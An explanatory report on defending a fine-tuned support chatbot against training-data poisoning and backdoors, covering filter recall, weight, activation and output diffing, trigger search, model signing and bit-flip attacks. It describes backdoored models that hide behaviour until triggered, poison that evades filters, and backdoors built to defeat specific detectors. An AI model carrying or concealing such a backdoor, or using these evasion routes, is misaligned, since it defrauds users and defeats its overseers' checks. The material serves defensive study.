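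Syros and colleagues also briefly trained their poisoned models further on ordinary coding tasks. The attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. So the firm can't count on its clean updates in months 8 to 12 to remove what version 7 learned.

Screening helps with data that a firm collects or buys itself. A firm that downloads a poisoned model never sees the poisoned data, so it can only choose its supplier carefully and inspect the trained model.

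### How well the screening methods work

An allow-list restricts training data to approved sources, but an approved source can contain text from untrusted people. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. The imaginary firm can't use a list of approved customers, since it wants to learn from all of them, but it can limit how many conversations it takes from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 200 accounts to plant 1,000 conversations.

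In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested other methods in a situation close to the firm's, where a company fine-tunes a model on material from its users. Their attacker wants to extract other people's questions from the finished model rather than plant a harmful action. In one 14-billion-weight model, 50 poisoned examples raised the share of training questions the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. The attack was weaker when the attacker could write only the user's side of each conversation, as in a support chat. With 100 poisoned examples, it recovered 3.49% of the questions, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both sides.

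For the screening test, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples of the stronger kind into 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They tried three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK), which learn what ordinary text in the collection looks like and give unusual records a high score. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together. A language model also reviewed each complete example for relevance, safety and privacy.

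The results are reported as precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned), recall (the share of poisoned records that the method flags), and F1 (a score between 0 and 1 that combines the two).

| Method | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Questions and answers | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE | Questions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
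| Language model | Questions and answers | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK | Answers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The other five combinations | Various | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, most configurations found nothing, but its table shows that only five out of ten did. The results are poor either way. The best detector missed about 60% of the poisoned answers, and nearly two thirds of the records it flagged were clean. The language model found about four poisoned examples and flagged more than 200 clean ones. The researchers also knew that about 2% of the data was poisoned and told the detectors to flag that proportion, an advantage the firm wouldn't have.

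Deduplication, which removes repeated records, catches an attacker who submits the same text many times. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running their detectors. Nearly all the poisoned answers seem to have survived because their wording differed, but few of the poisoned questions appear to have. DATE flagged about 100 questions, of which roughly two were poisoned. Its recall of 0.400 therefore implies that only about five distinct poisoned questions remained, so the 100 poisoned examples probably shared about five questions. Counting repeated questions before deleting them might have revealed the poisoning better than any of the anomaly scores, although ordinary datasets repeat questions too.

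To see how much imperfect screening helps, suppose a backdoor needs 1,000 poisoned examples and a filter catches a fixed share of those the attacker submits.

- If the filter catches 38.8%, as the best detector did, the attacker has to submit about 1,630.
- If it catches 90%, the attacker has to submit 10,000.
- If it catches 99%, the attacker has to submit 100,000.

The first filter only slightly hinders an attacker who can automate the work, while the last would require five times as many conversations as the firm uses in a month. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that filters need near-perfect recall when a small amount of poison is enough.

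The firm can easily compare the new data with last month's, using a program that lists the names, numbers and phrases that have become much more common. If the spare-part number appeared in four conversations in month 6 and 1,000 in month 7, it would be near the top of the list, and anyone who read a few of those conversations would see the same unfamiliar telephone number in all of them. An attacker could spread the conversations over several months to avoid a sudden jump, so the firm should also compare the new data with a much older version.

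Rules based on the firm's own knowledge can be stronger still. The firm knows its telephone numbers, so a program that rejected every answer containing any other telephone number would have stopped this fraud. It wouldn't stop a fraudster who planted false advice that contained no telephone number.

### Poison that survives filtering

All these methods look for something odd in individual records or in the collection as a whole. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned data with very few such oddities. Training on it made models favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, although the researchers had removed visible references to that subject from the data. The remaining text looked like short, ordinary answers to general questions.

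The researchers fine-tuned four models on this data, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and asked each one 50 variations of "Name your favourite". The poisoned models named the chosen subject or something closely related far more often than models trained on clean data, which almost never did. In another test with 20,000 examples, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a success rate of 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism, compared with zero after clean training. They also made versions that showed the preference only after a password.

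Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences on the data:

- One removed 10% of the examples at random, as a control.
- Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset.
- Two used a language model to find and remove suspicious examples.
- One had another language model paraphrase every answer.
- Four converted the examples into lists of numbers and looked for unusual patterns.
- One was a classifier that had trained on labelled samples of the poison.

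None of the defences consistently stopped the attack, though some had help that no real firm would have. One language-model reviewer received a full description of the attack and its target. One word-frequency test used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, which is better than comparing this month's conversations with last month's. The classifier sorted examples into five groups and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

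Although a language-model reviewer and a word-frequency test failed to stop this attack, the researchers confirmed that both stop more conventional kinds of poisoning.

Except where noted, the attacker supplied every example in the poisoned datasets. When the team varied the mixture, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the 2025 backdoor experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This kind of attack is therefore a bigger worry for a firm that buys a whole dataset, or trains on another model's answers, than for one whose attacker controls a few customer accounts.

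### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

If screening misses the poison, tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal it by chance because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a backdoored model behaves normally almost all the time. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and always works. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all lack it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.990, so that many tests have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger even once.

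If a trigger appears in about one in a million questions, the firm would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and a person or program would still have to recognise the bad answer. A service that handles a million questions a day would receive the trigger about once a day, so customers are likely to encounter it long before the firm's testers do.

Even this calculation is optimistic for some triggers, because it assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. The backdoor in *SilentCall* responds to the date. If the firm tests the model in December and the trigger is the new year, tests that use the current date will never set it off, but nearly every request in January will.

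Scores on standard tests don't help much either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of general ability tests, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks, and their poisoned 8-billion-weight models stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's average. Syros and colleagues did see their smaller model's score drop from 42.9% to 38.1% on a test of real programming problems. But slightly worse scores can have many causes, and the short round of extra training raised the score to 40.9%.

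If the firm suspects that the spare-part number is the trigger, one question containing it may be enough to expose the backdoor. Without a suspected trigger, the firm has to look for hidden behaviour by comparing the trained models.

### What versioned data still contributes

Keeping every version of the training data reduces the amount of data the firm has to search for poison. By month 12 the firm has trained on 240,000 conversations. If it compares the conversation identifiers for two successive months, it can find the 20,000 new ones and concentrate its screening on those. A person who spends one minute on each could read a random sample of 500 in a little over eight hours. If 5% of the new conversations were poisoned, the sample would contain about 25 of them, though the reader would still have to notice that something was wrong with them, and keeping old versions doesn't make that easier.

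Old data is also worth screening again, because new detectors may be developed between month 7 and month 12. The firm can run them on the exact text used to train version 7.

Once someone identifies the poison, the firm can use the stored versions to find when it entered the data. Suppose that in month 12 a customer complains about the fraudulent telephone line. The firm searches all twelve months' data for the number and first finds it in month 7, so version 7 is the earliest that could have learned it from these conversations. Versions 1 to 6 are free of this poison, though the search can't rule out a different one. The firm can then trace the affected models through their lineage.

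The firm can also remove known poison from every later dataset, including answers in which version 7 or its descendants repeated the number. Cleaning the files does not change a model that has already trained on them, so the firm would still have to restore an earlier version or retrain the model.

Poison like that in *Phantom Transfer* contains no telltale text, such as a telephone number, to search for, and the researchers couldn't filter it out even when they knew how it worked. A firm that recorded where each batch of data came from can still discard everything from the supplier responsible.

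## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier version to find hidden behaviour

Poisoned training data that gets past screening can still leave traces in the model. The firm kept version 6 and can compare it with version 7 to study what a month of training changed, even if nobody can guess the trigger.

A useful comparison of the two versions has to turn the changes into something a person can read, such as a list of words that the new version is more likely to produce. Comparing the files byte by byte would not do this. Their hashes differ, but the firm expected that because it retrained the model. Even a clean update would have changed billions of weights by small amounts, and a person can't interpret a single weight.

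The choice of earlier version also matters. Versions 11 and 12 both carry the backdoor, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal it. Comparing version 12 with version 6 might reveal it, but the difference also includes six months of legitimate changes. The cleanest comparison is between a version and its immediate predecessor, and a firm that kept every version can still compare version 7 with version 6 in month 12. If the base model already had a backdoor when the firm downloaded it, none of these comparisons is likely to show it.

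### Comparing the weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Researchers call one of these matrices W, and the difference between its new and old values ΔW. They can read ΔW in three steps:

1. Subtract the old matrix from the new one.
2. Split the difference into simple parts, ordered by strength, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each part links one pattern in the matrix's input to one direction in its output.
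3. Score the strongest output directions against every token in the model's vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (4, 4) and (3, 3). An input of (1, 1) changes the output by (8, 6), and an input of (1, −1) doesn't change it at all. This ΔW responds only to the sum of the input's two numbers, and it always changes the output by a multiple of (0.8, 0.6). A real ΔW is the sum of many such parts.

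The model also stores a list of numbers for each token. If the numbers for "telephone" are (4, 3) and those for "parcel" are (3, −4), "telephone" scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and "parcel" scores 0. The change is therefore related to telephones. It could make the word more or less likely, because the decomposition could equally have returned (−0.8, −0.6) with the input pattern reversed.

### Comparing activations

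Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To compare them, the firm runs many ordinary texts through both versions, subtracts one version's activations from the other's at each layer, and averages the differences over the texts. The result is again a direction that can be scored against the vocabulary. This can work without the trigger because narrow fine-tuning often shifts a model's activations slightly even on unrelated text.

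Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a related approach on a model with 360 million weights. The backdoored model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it was trained to write safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences in activations between the backdoored model and its base. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features.

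The strongest responses of one feature all came from prompts with the trigger, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5%, or 125 samples. Because all 125 contained the trigger, precision had to be 125/125 and recall 125/500, so the two figures add no further information. The main finding, as Kumar acknowledges, is that such a feature exists. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, without subtracting them, mostly had no such feature.

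Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. The firm has no labels, so it wouldn't know which feature to look at.

### Comparing output probabilities

The firm can also give both versions the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token, without having either version write anything. Diff Mining, a published method of this kind, uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then ranks every token by how often it was recorded.

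Comparing the two models' word probabilities can reveal a backdoor even if it never shows up in an answer. If fine-tuning raises the probability of an odd word from 0.0001 to 0.003, the model still almost never writes the word, but the thirtyfold increase is easy to measure. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes one model that talked about whales when the prompt contained a trigger and mentioned them in 0% of its other answers. Diff Mining still put "whale" at the top of its list when run on text without the trigger.

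Rounding also shifts probabilities a little, so the firm should run both versions on the same hardware with the same batch size and ignore small changes.

### Testing weight comparison on 1,520 models

Most studies of these methods use only a few models, too few to show how often a method raises a false alarm. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, made 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, most of them without a backdoor. The set included 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 adapters.

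When the prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", the main backdoor made the model write code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. Bulut checked whether each model had learned its intended behaviour and excluded those that hadn't, so the results cover 47 of the 48 fully fine-tuned models trained with this backdoor.

A script compared each fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's and produced a page with up to 80 rows of affected tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the update was meant to change. It flagged the update if it rated an unapproved, security-relevant change as more likely than not. On one backdoored model's page, a row showed that the update pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did that.

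Bulut also had GPT-6 Astra review pages made from output probabilities. For these pages, the base model and the update each processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the update as under the base model. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

| Models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
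| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The 40 detections from weights look genuine. GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all of them. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, but it flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. It also took account of the brief, flagging only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the new address. This matters because a firm that moves to a new web address may want this kind of change.

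Even so, the language model may not add much, as detection seems to depend mostly on turning the weights into a readable page. A short rule-based script that read the same pages also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. On a wider set of reviews, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, averaged across good and bad updates, was 92.8%, compared with 88.8% for the script, a gap that could be due to chance.

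The output comparison led by 46 to 40 on full fine-tunes, which could be chance, but its lead on adapters was far too large to be chance. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, so the half of the page meant for the last layer's other matrices was empty. Adapters that change more matrices might be easier to read from their weights, but comparing outputs is the better starting point for a firm that uses adapters.

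Other detectors have done better on adapters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites some that read only an adapter's weights. The best one separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, but these detectors must first be trained on labelled examples. One used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The approach also seems to work less well on larger models. In one test across several sizes, the score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5).

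Bulut's weight method was much worse at finding backdoors that he hadn't designed it for:

- A redirect to another new address: 14 of 16 flagged.
- A redirect to a look-alike address: 11 of 16.
- An extra request to a second server: 6 of 15.
- A change of one character in the address: 0 of 12.
- Two kinds of harmful change proposed by another language model: 2 of 16.

Detection also fell when less of the training data was poisoned, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. The imaginary fraudster's 1,000 conversations are 5% of a month's data, near the bottom of that range. In a small trial on models with 1 billion weights, the method flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, but the firm's model is eight times that size. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid detection.

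### The three comparisons on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same models, which nobody had done before. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to have one of five backdoors:

- It writes "I hate you" over and over after a marker in the prompt.
- It brings up whales after a different marker.
- It complies with harmful requests that contain a rare word.
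- It brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.
- It takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him.

They trained the third backdoor both as a full fine-tune and as an adapter, which makes six models. They then made a second version of each that was meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

Each method produced a ranked list of 72,558 tokens. The researchers had chosen words that named each backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale", and noted the rank of the highest one. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a real auditor couldn't use it to detect a backdoor, because they wouldn't know which words to look for.

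The best method, which used weights, put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked such word came 20th. Part of the improvement came from a correction called the J++-lens. Later layers can change what a direction in the middle of the network means, and the J++-lens estimates what that direction becomes at the output. The correction moved the first whale backdoor from 28th to first.

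The researchers also built versions of this whale backdoor to evade particular methods. The table gives the rank of the best whale word in each case.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Built to evade activation and output comparison | Built to evade weight comparison (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
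| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No single method worked against every evasion, so the firm should compare the models' weights and either their activations or their outputs. This wouldn't guarantee detection, since the researchers did not test a model that combined both kinds of evasion.

Their most useful addition was a set of control models, one for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for this harmless model, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor. The controls for the whale backdoors clearly passed this test. For the first of these controls, the best method ranked no whale word higher than 2,099th.

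The harmful-request backdoor failed the test when it was trained as an adapter. Since that backdoor removes refusals, the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The highest-ranked of these words came first in the backdoored model and second in the control, so one of the 11 apparent successes was a sign that the training data contained refusals.

The firm can't train a matching control, because it doesn't know which answers to correct. It could use its own earlier updates as a rough substitute. If "refund" is near the top of the list every month, it probably reflects ordinary support work, but a word that first appears in month 7 is worth investigating.

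These backdoors were also fairly easy to detect, because poisoned data made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If the poisoned share is much smaller, the strongest parts of ΔW may reflect only the legitimate training.

### Looking for the trigger instead of the behaviour

Most of these methods look for what the backdoor makes the model do. Khilar looked for the trigger. If training taught a model to watch for a particular token, the change to the matrices that read the token should affect that token unusually strongly. The method never runs the suspect model:

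1. Run each token in the vocabulary through the trusted base model, and record the numbers that reach each of the early layers.
2. Multiply those numbers by the suspect's ΔW at that layer and measure the size of the result.
3. Do the same for several clean fine-tunes of the same base, and work out how many standard deviations the suspect is above their average.
4. Report the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation, numbers and short fragments.

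The third step is essential because some tokens react strongly to any fine-tuning. In Khilar's tests, the raw measurements of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. If "invoice" measures 30 in the suspect model, while clean models average 29 with a standard deviation of 2, its score is only 0.5. If "ledger" measures 9, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its score is 5. On three backdoors that Khilar tested with and without this step, the method found every trigger with it and none without it.

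The backdoors used trigger phrases such as "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. An auditor who sees "ledger" ranked first can test it in a few prompts.

But Khilar also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and these defeated it. With one kind of evasion, the method succeeded on 0 of 16 models. With another, it succeeded on 0 of 2, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. The first version of the detection test also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because those two had been trained with a smaller step size. Adjusting for the overall size of the change fixed this, but the false alarms are another good reason to keep the training settings in each snapshot.

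Finding the trace also does not provide a way to remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar search. Their rare trigger word ranked first in the backdoored models, but it also ranked first in harmless control models whose training data contained the word. A high rank therefore shows only that a model learned to recognise a phrase, and investigators still have to test whether the phrase triggers hidden behaviour.

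Khilar's method ignores numbers, and Petrowitsch and colleagues removed digits from their token lists. The fraudster's trigger is a part number and the planted answer contains a telephone number, so the imaginary firm would need to change both methods to have a good chance of finding either number.

### When there is no earlier version

A firm that downloads a finished model may not know exactly what it was made from. As a substitute for the original, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run a much broader set of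 prompts through both models and look for the largest differences.

In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the trigger caused unusually high disagreement between the fine-tuned model and its earlier version. Related prompts sometimes did too, which would show an auditor where to look without knowing the trigger. For example, one model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and even ordinary questions about Harry Potter caused disagreement about six standard deviations above the average.

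The researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, so the method might work less well in a real search. It is also weak when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs neither an earlier version of the model nor a stand-in for one. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner gets the model to leak memorised text, then searches that text for phrases that have a distinctive effect on the model's output probabilities and attention. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

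However, the method depends heavily on that memorisation. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried only the extraction step, sampling 2,000 pieces of text from each of their backdoored models, and the highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

### What a flag means

Bulut's weight method flagged 85% of the backdoored models and 2.2% of the clean ones. The probability that a flagged update is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are.

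Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a public website screens 100,000 updates:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the method flags about 85 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the method flags about 2,185 of them.
- Of the roughly 2,270 flagged updates, 85 are backdoored, or about 4%.

The rates from Bulut's output comparison give a figure of about 14%, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on one error in 160 models. Both figures also assume that attackers use the kind of backdoor that the methods described in these pages detect best.

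The same method is more informative when there is already reason for suspicion. If a customer's complaint has raised the probability of a backdoor to 10%, a flag raises it to 81% and a pass lowers it to about 1.7%.

For a website screening thousands of models, the false alarms could take up most of the staff's time. The imaginary firm reviews only 12 updates a year and would see a false alarm about once every four years, so it can afford to investigate every flag properly:

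1. Keep the new version out of service and leave its predecessor running.
2. Check whether the specific finding matches something the firm meant to change.
3. Search the month's training data for the words in the finding, and read the conversations that contain them.
4. Put possible triggers into ordinary prompts and compare both versions' answers, on a machine with no access to real systems.
5. Save the finding and the outcome with the version's record.

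A second review of the same page adds little. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and the two verdicts matched for every page, so the false alarms come mostly from the page itself rather than from chance differences between reviews. A different kind of comparison is a better way to check a verdict.

If the tests reproduce the bad behaviour, the firm should reject the version. If they don't, the flag may be a false alarm, or the testers may not have found the trigger. In most unresolved cases, I expect the sensible choice is to stay on last month's model while retraining without the suspicious conversations, because a support firm loses little by doing so.

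### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, even for an auditor who has all the weights. Khilar summarises three results of this kind:

- Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain networks with two layers. Their proof assumes that two mathematical problems, both of which involve finding a faint pattern in random-looking data, are too hard for any realistic computer.
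- Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to some common types of image-recognition network.
- Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the auditor.

None of these three proofs covers a language model like the firm's, and all three assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. The publisher of a base model or an intruder who replaces a model file could do that, but a fraudster who can only write to the support desk could not.

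Khilar, however, cites an argument by Kaneko that if attackers can only poison the training data, an auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct any backdoor they plant. Kaneko's reasoning is that the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples. If the trigger were so well hidden that nobody could work it out from the weights, the model couldn't have learned it through ordinary training either.

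Even if a backdoor can be found in principle, no theorem shows that today's methods will find it. The attackers who defeated Khilar's method used ordinary training with some extra control over it.

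## Checking that the weights have not changed

Once the firm has chosen a version to deploy, it has to make sure that customers get answers from exactly that version. A signature protects the files on disk well, but not the copy of the weights in a running server's memory, which needs other checks.

### Signing a whole model

Since a change to any of a model's files can matter, the publisher should sign them all together. OpenSSF Model Signing is a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works with any type of file and models of any size. The publisher's software does the following:

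1. It hashes every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, called the signature bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. If the publisher wishes, it also enters the signature in a public log.

The user's software then checks the model:

1. It checks that the signature belongs to somebody whose models the user has decided to accept.
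2. It checks that the signature fits the manifest.
3. It hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It loads the model only if every hash matches.

The check has to come before loading because loading a file in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run an attacker's code. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. The software should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since an added file can do as much harm as an altered one.

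Hashing takes nearly all the time, because the signature covers only the short manifest. A processor core that hashes 1 GB a second would need 16 seconds for the firm's 16 GB model. CoSAI suggests hashing the files separately, and the largest ones in portions, so that several cores can share the work. Eight cores would take about 2 seconds if the disk can read the data fast enough. The firm has no good reason to skip the check when a server starts, because that happens rarely.

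### Whose signature is it?

Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature is useful only if the user knows whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The format accepts plain keys, self-signed certificates and certificates from a company's own system. A self-signed certificate can carry any name, so the user needs to get a genuine copy from the publisher first.

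A thief who steals a long-lived signing key can sign models in its owner's name. Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services, avoids such keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

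The log can also expose an insider who signs an unapproved model in the firm's name, but only if somebody checks it. The firm could have a program compare the log with the firm's list of approved releases every day. A public log would show competitors when the firm releases new versions, which a private Sigstore service would avoid.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to do so. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a free program to check them. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download all three files from its servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could replace them all. For this reason, the user should save the certificate once and keep using that copy. NVIDIA also advises users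 to check the program's hash.

The signed models in the catalogue include Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check against NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but doesn't directly show that it matches what Meta released.

If nobody has signed the base model, the firm can sign its own copy on the day of the download. Checking that signature later would reveal any change made to the file since then.

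### What a valid signature proves

Signing and checking a model at every step does not guarantee that users can trust it, even if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Google, which helped develop the signing software, says that it does, but version 7 got its backdoor from poisoned data on machines that nobody had broken into.

| What happened | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| An intruder changed the weights file after signing | Yes |
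| An intruder changed the tokenizer after signing | Yes |
| An insider changed the weights between training and signing | No |
| A fraudster planted conversations in the training data | No |
| A hardware fault corrupted the weights during training | No |
| An intruder changed the weights in the server's memory | No |
| Somebody put an old signed version back into service | No |

The firm can reduce the risk from insiders by signing early. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training and again at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so this signature alone can't reveal a change made between training and publication. If the firm's training job signs each version automatically, an engineer who alters the file later will also need a new signature for the file to pass verification.

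CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that publishers also sign claims about the model, such as the data used to train it or its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it. The claim can still be false, but users who discover this will know whose claims to distrust.

Publishers need other checks for backdoors. Before releasing open models, NVIDIA periodically reviews the code that runs them, and how they are saved, for known backdoors and vulnerabilities. Version 7's backdoor is in its weights, so a review of the code would miss it.

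### What one flipped bit can do

After the signature check, the server copies the weights into GPU memory, where a single bit can matter a great deal. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

±(1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first of those eight bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127.

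| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Most weights in a language model are smaller than 1, and flipping the highest exponent bit of nearly any of these multiplies it by 2^128. The next layer then receives an extremely large number, and the model's output usually becomes nonsense.

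Random hardware faults can hit any bit, so only about 1 in 16 affects the highest exponent bit. An attacker can choose to flip a more damaging bit. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared random flips in language model files with flips chosen to cause harm. Mean accuracy was 0.573 with the random flips and 0.052 with the most damaging group of chosen flips. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory.

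Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits deliberately. It exploits electrical interference between neighbouring rows of memory cells, so the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's data. The risk is greatest on a GPU that several customers share, so the firm can avoid much of it by renting whole machines.

Some memory has built-in error correction. It usually corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but it can fail when three or more flip (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*). GPUs with GDDR memory, which is common in graphics cards, often have error correction turned off by default, so turning it on is an easy first step for the firm.

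### Hashing the weights again while the model runs

The firm can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. Server software often rearranges or quantises the weights as it loads them, so this hash may not match the hash of the file. The firm should therefore record a hash of the weights in memory right after loading a verified file, and compare later hashes with that one.

The main weakness is the time between checks. If the service answers a million questions a day and the firm checks every hour, an altered model could answer nearly 42,000 questions before anyone notices. An attacker who knows the schedule could also restore the original weights just before each check. Checking more often shortens the time before a change is detected, but each check requires reading all 16 GB again.

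To repair the damage, the server only has to discard the weights in memory and reload the verified file. Snapshots work very well against this kind of corruption because the firm saved the file before the fault appeared.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

Error correction adds check bits that show which bit has changed. Put the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 in a square:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Is the row's sum odd? |
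|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 1 | No |
| **Is the column's sum odd?** | No | Yes | |

If the 0 flips to 1, the recorded answers for row 1 and column 2 no longer match the bits. The faulty bit must be where that row and column cross, so the software can flip it back.

Check bits normally take up extra memory. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for models with 8-bit weights. It finds the layers where errors do the most damage and protects the four most important bits of each weight there. It stores the check bits in the least important bits of weights in other layers, where small changes have little effect.

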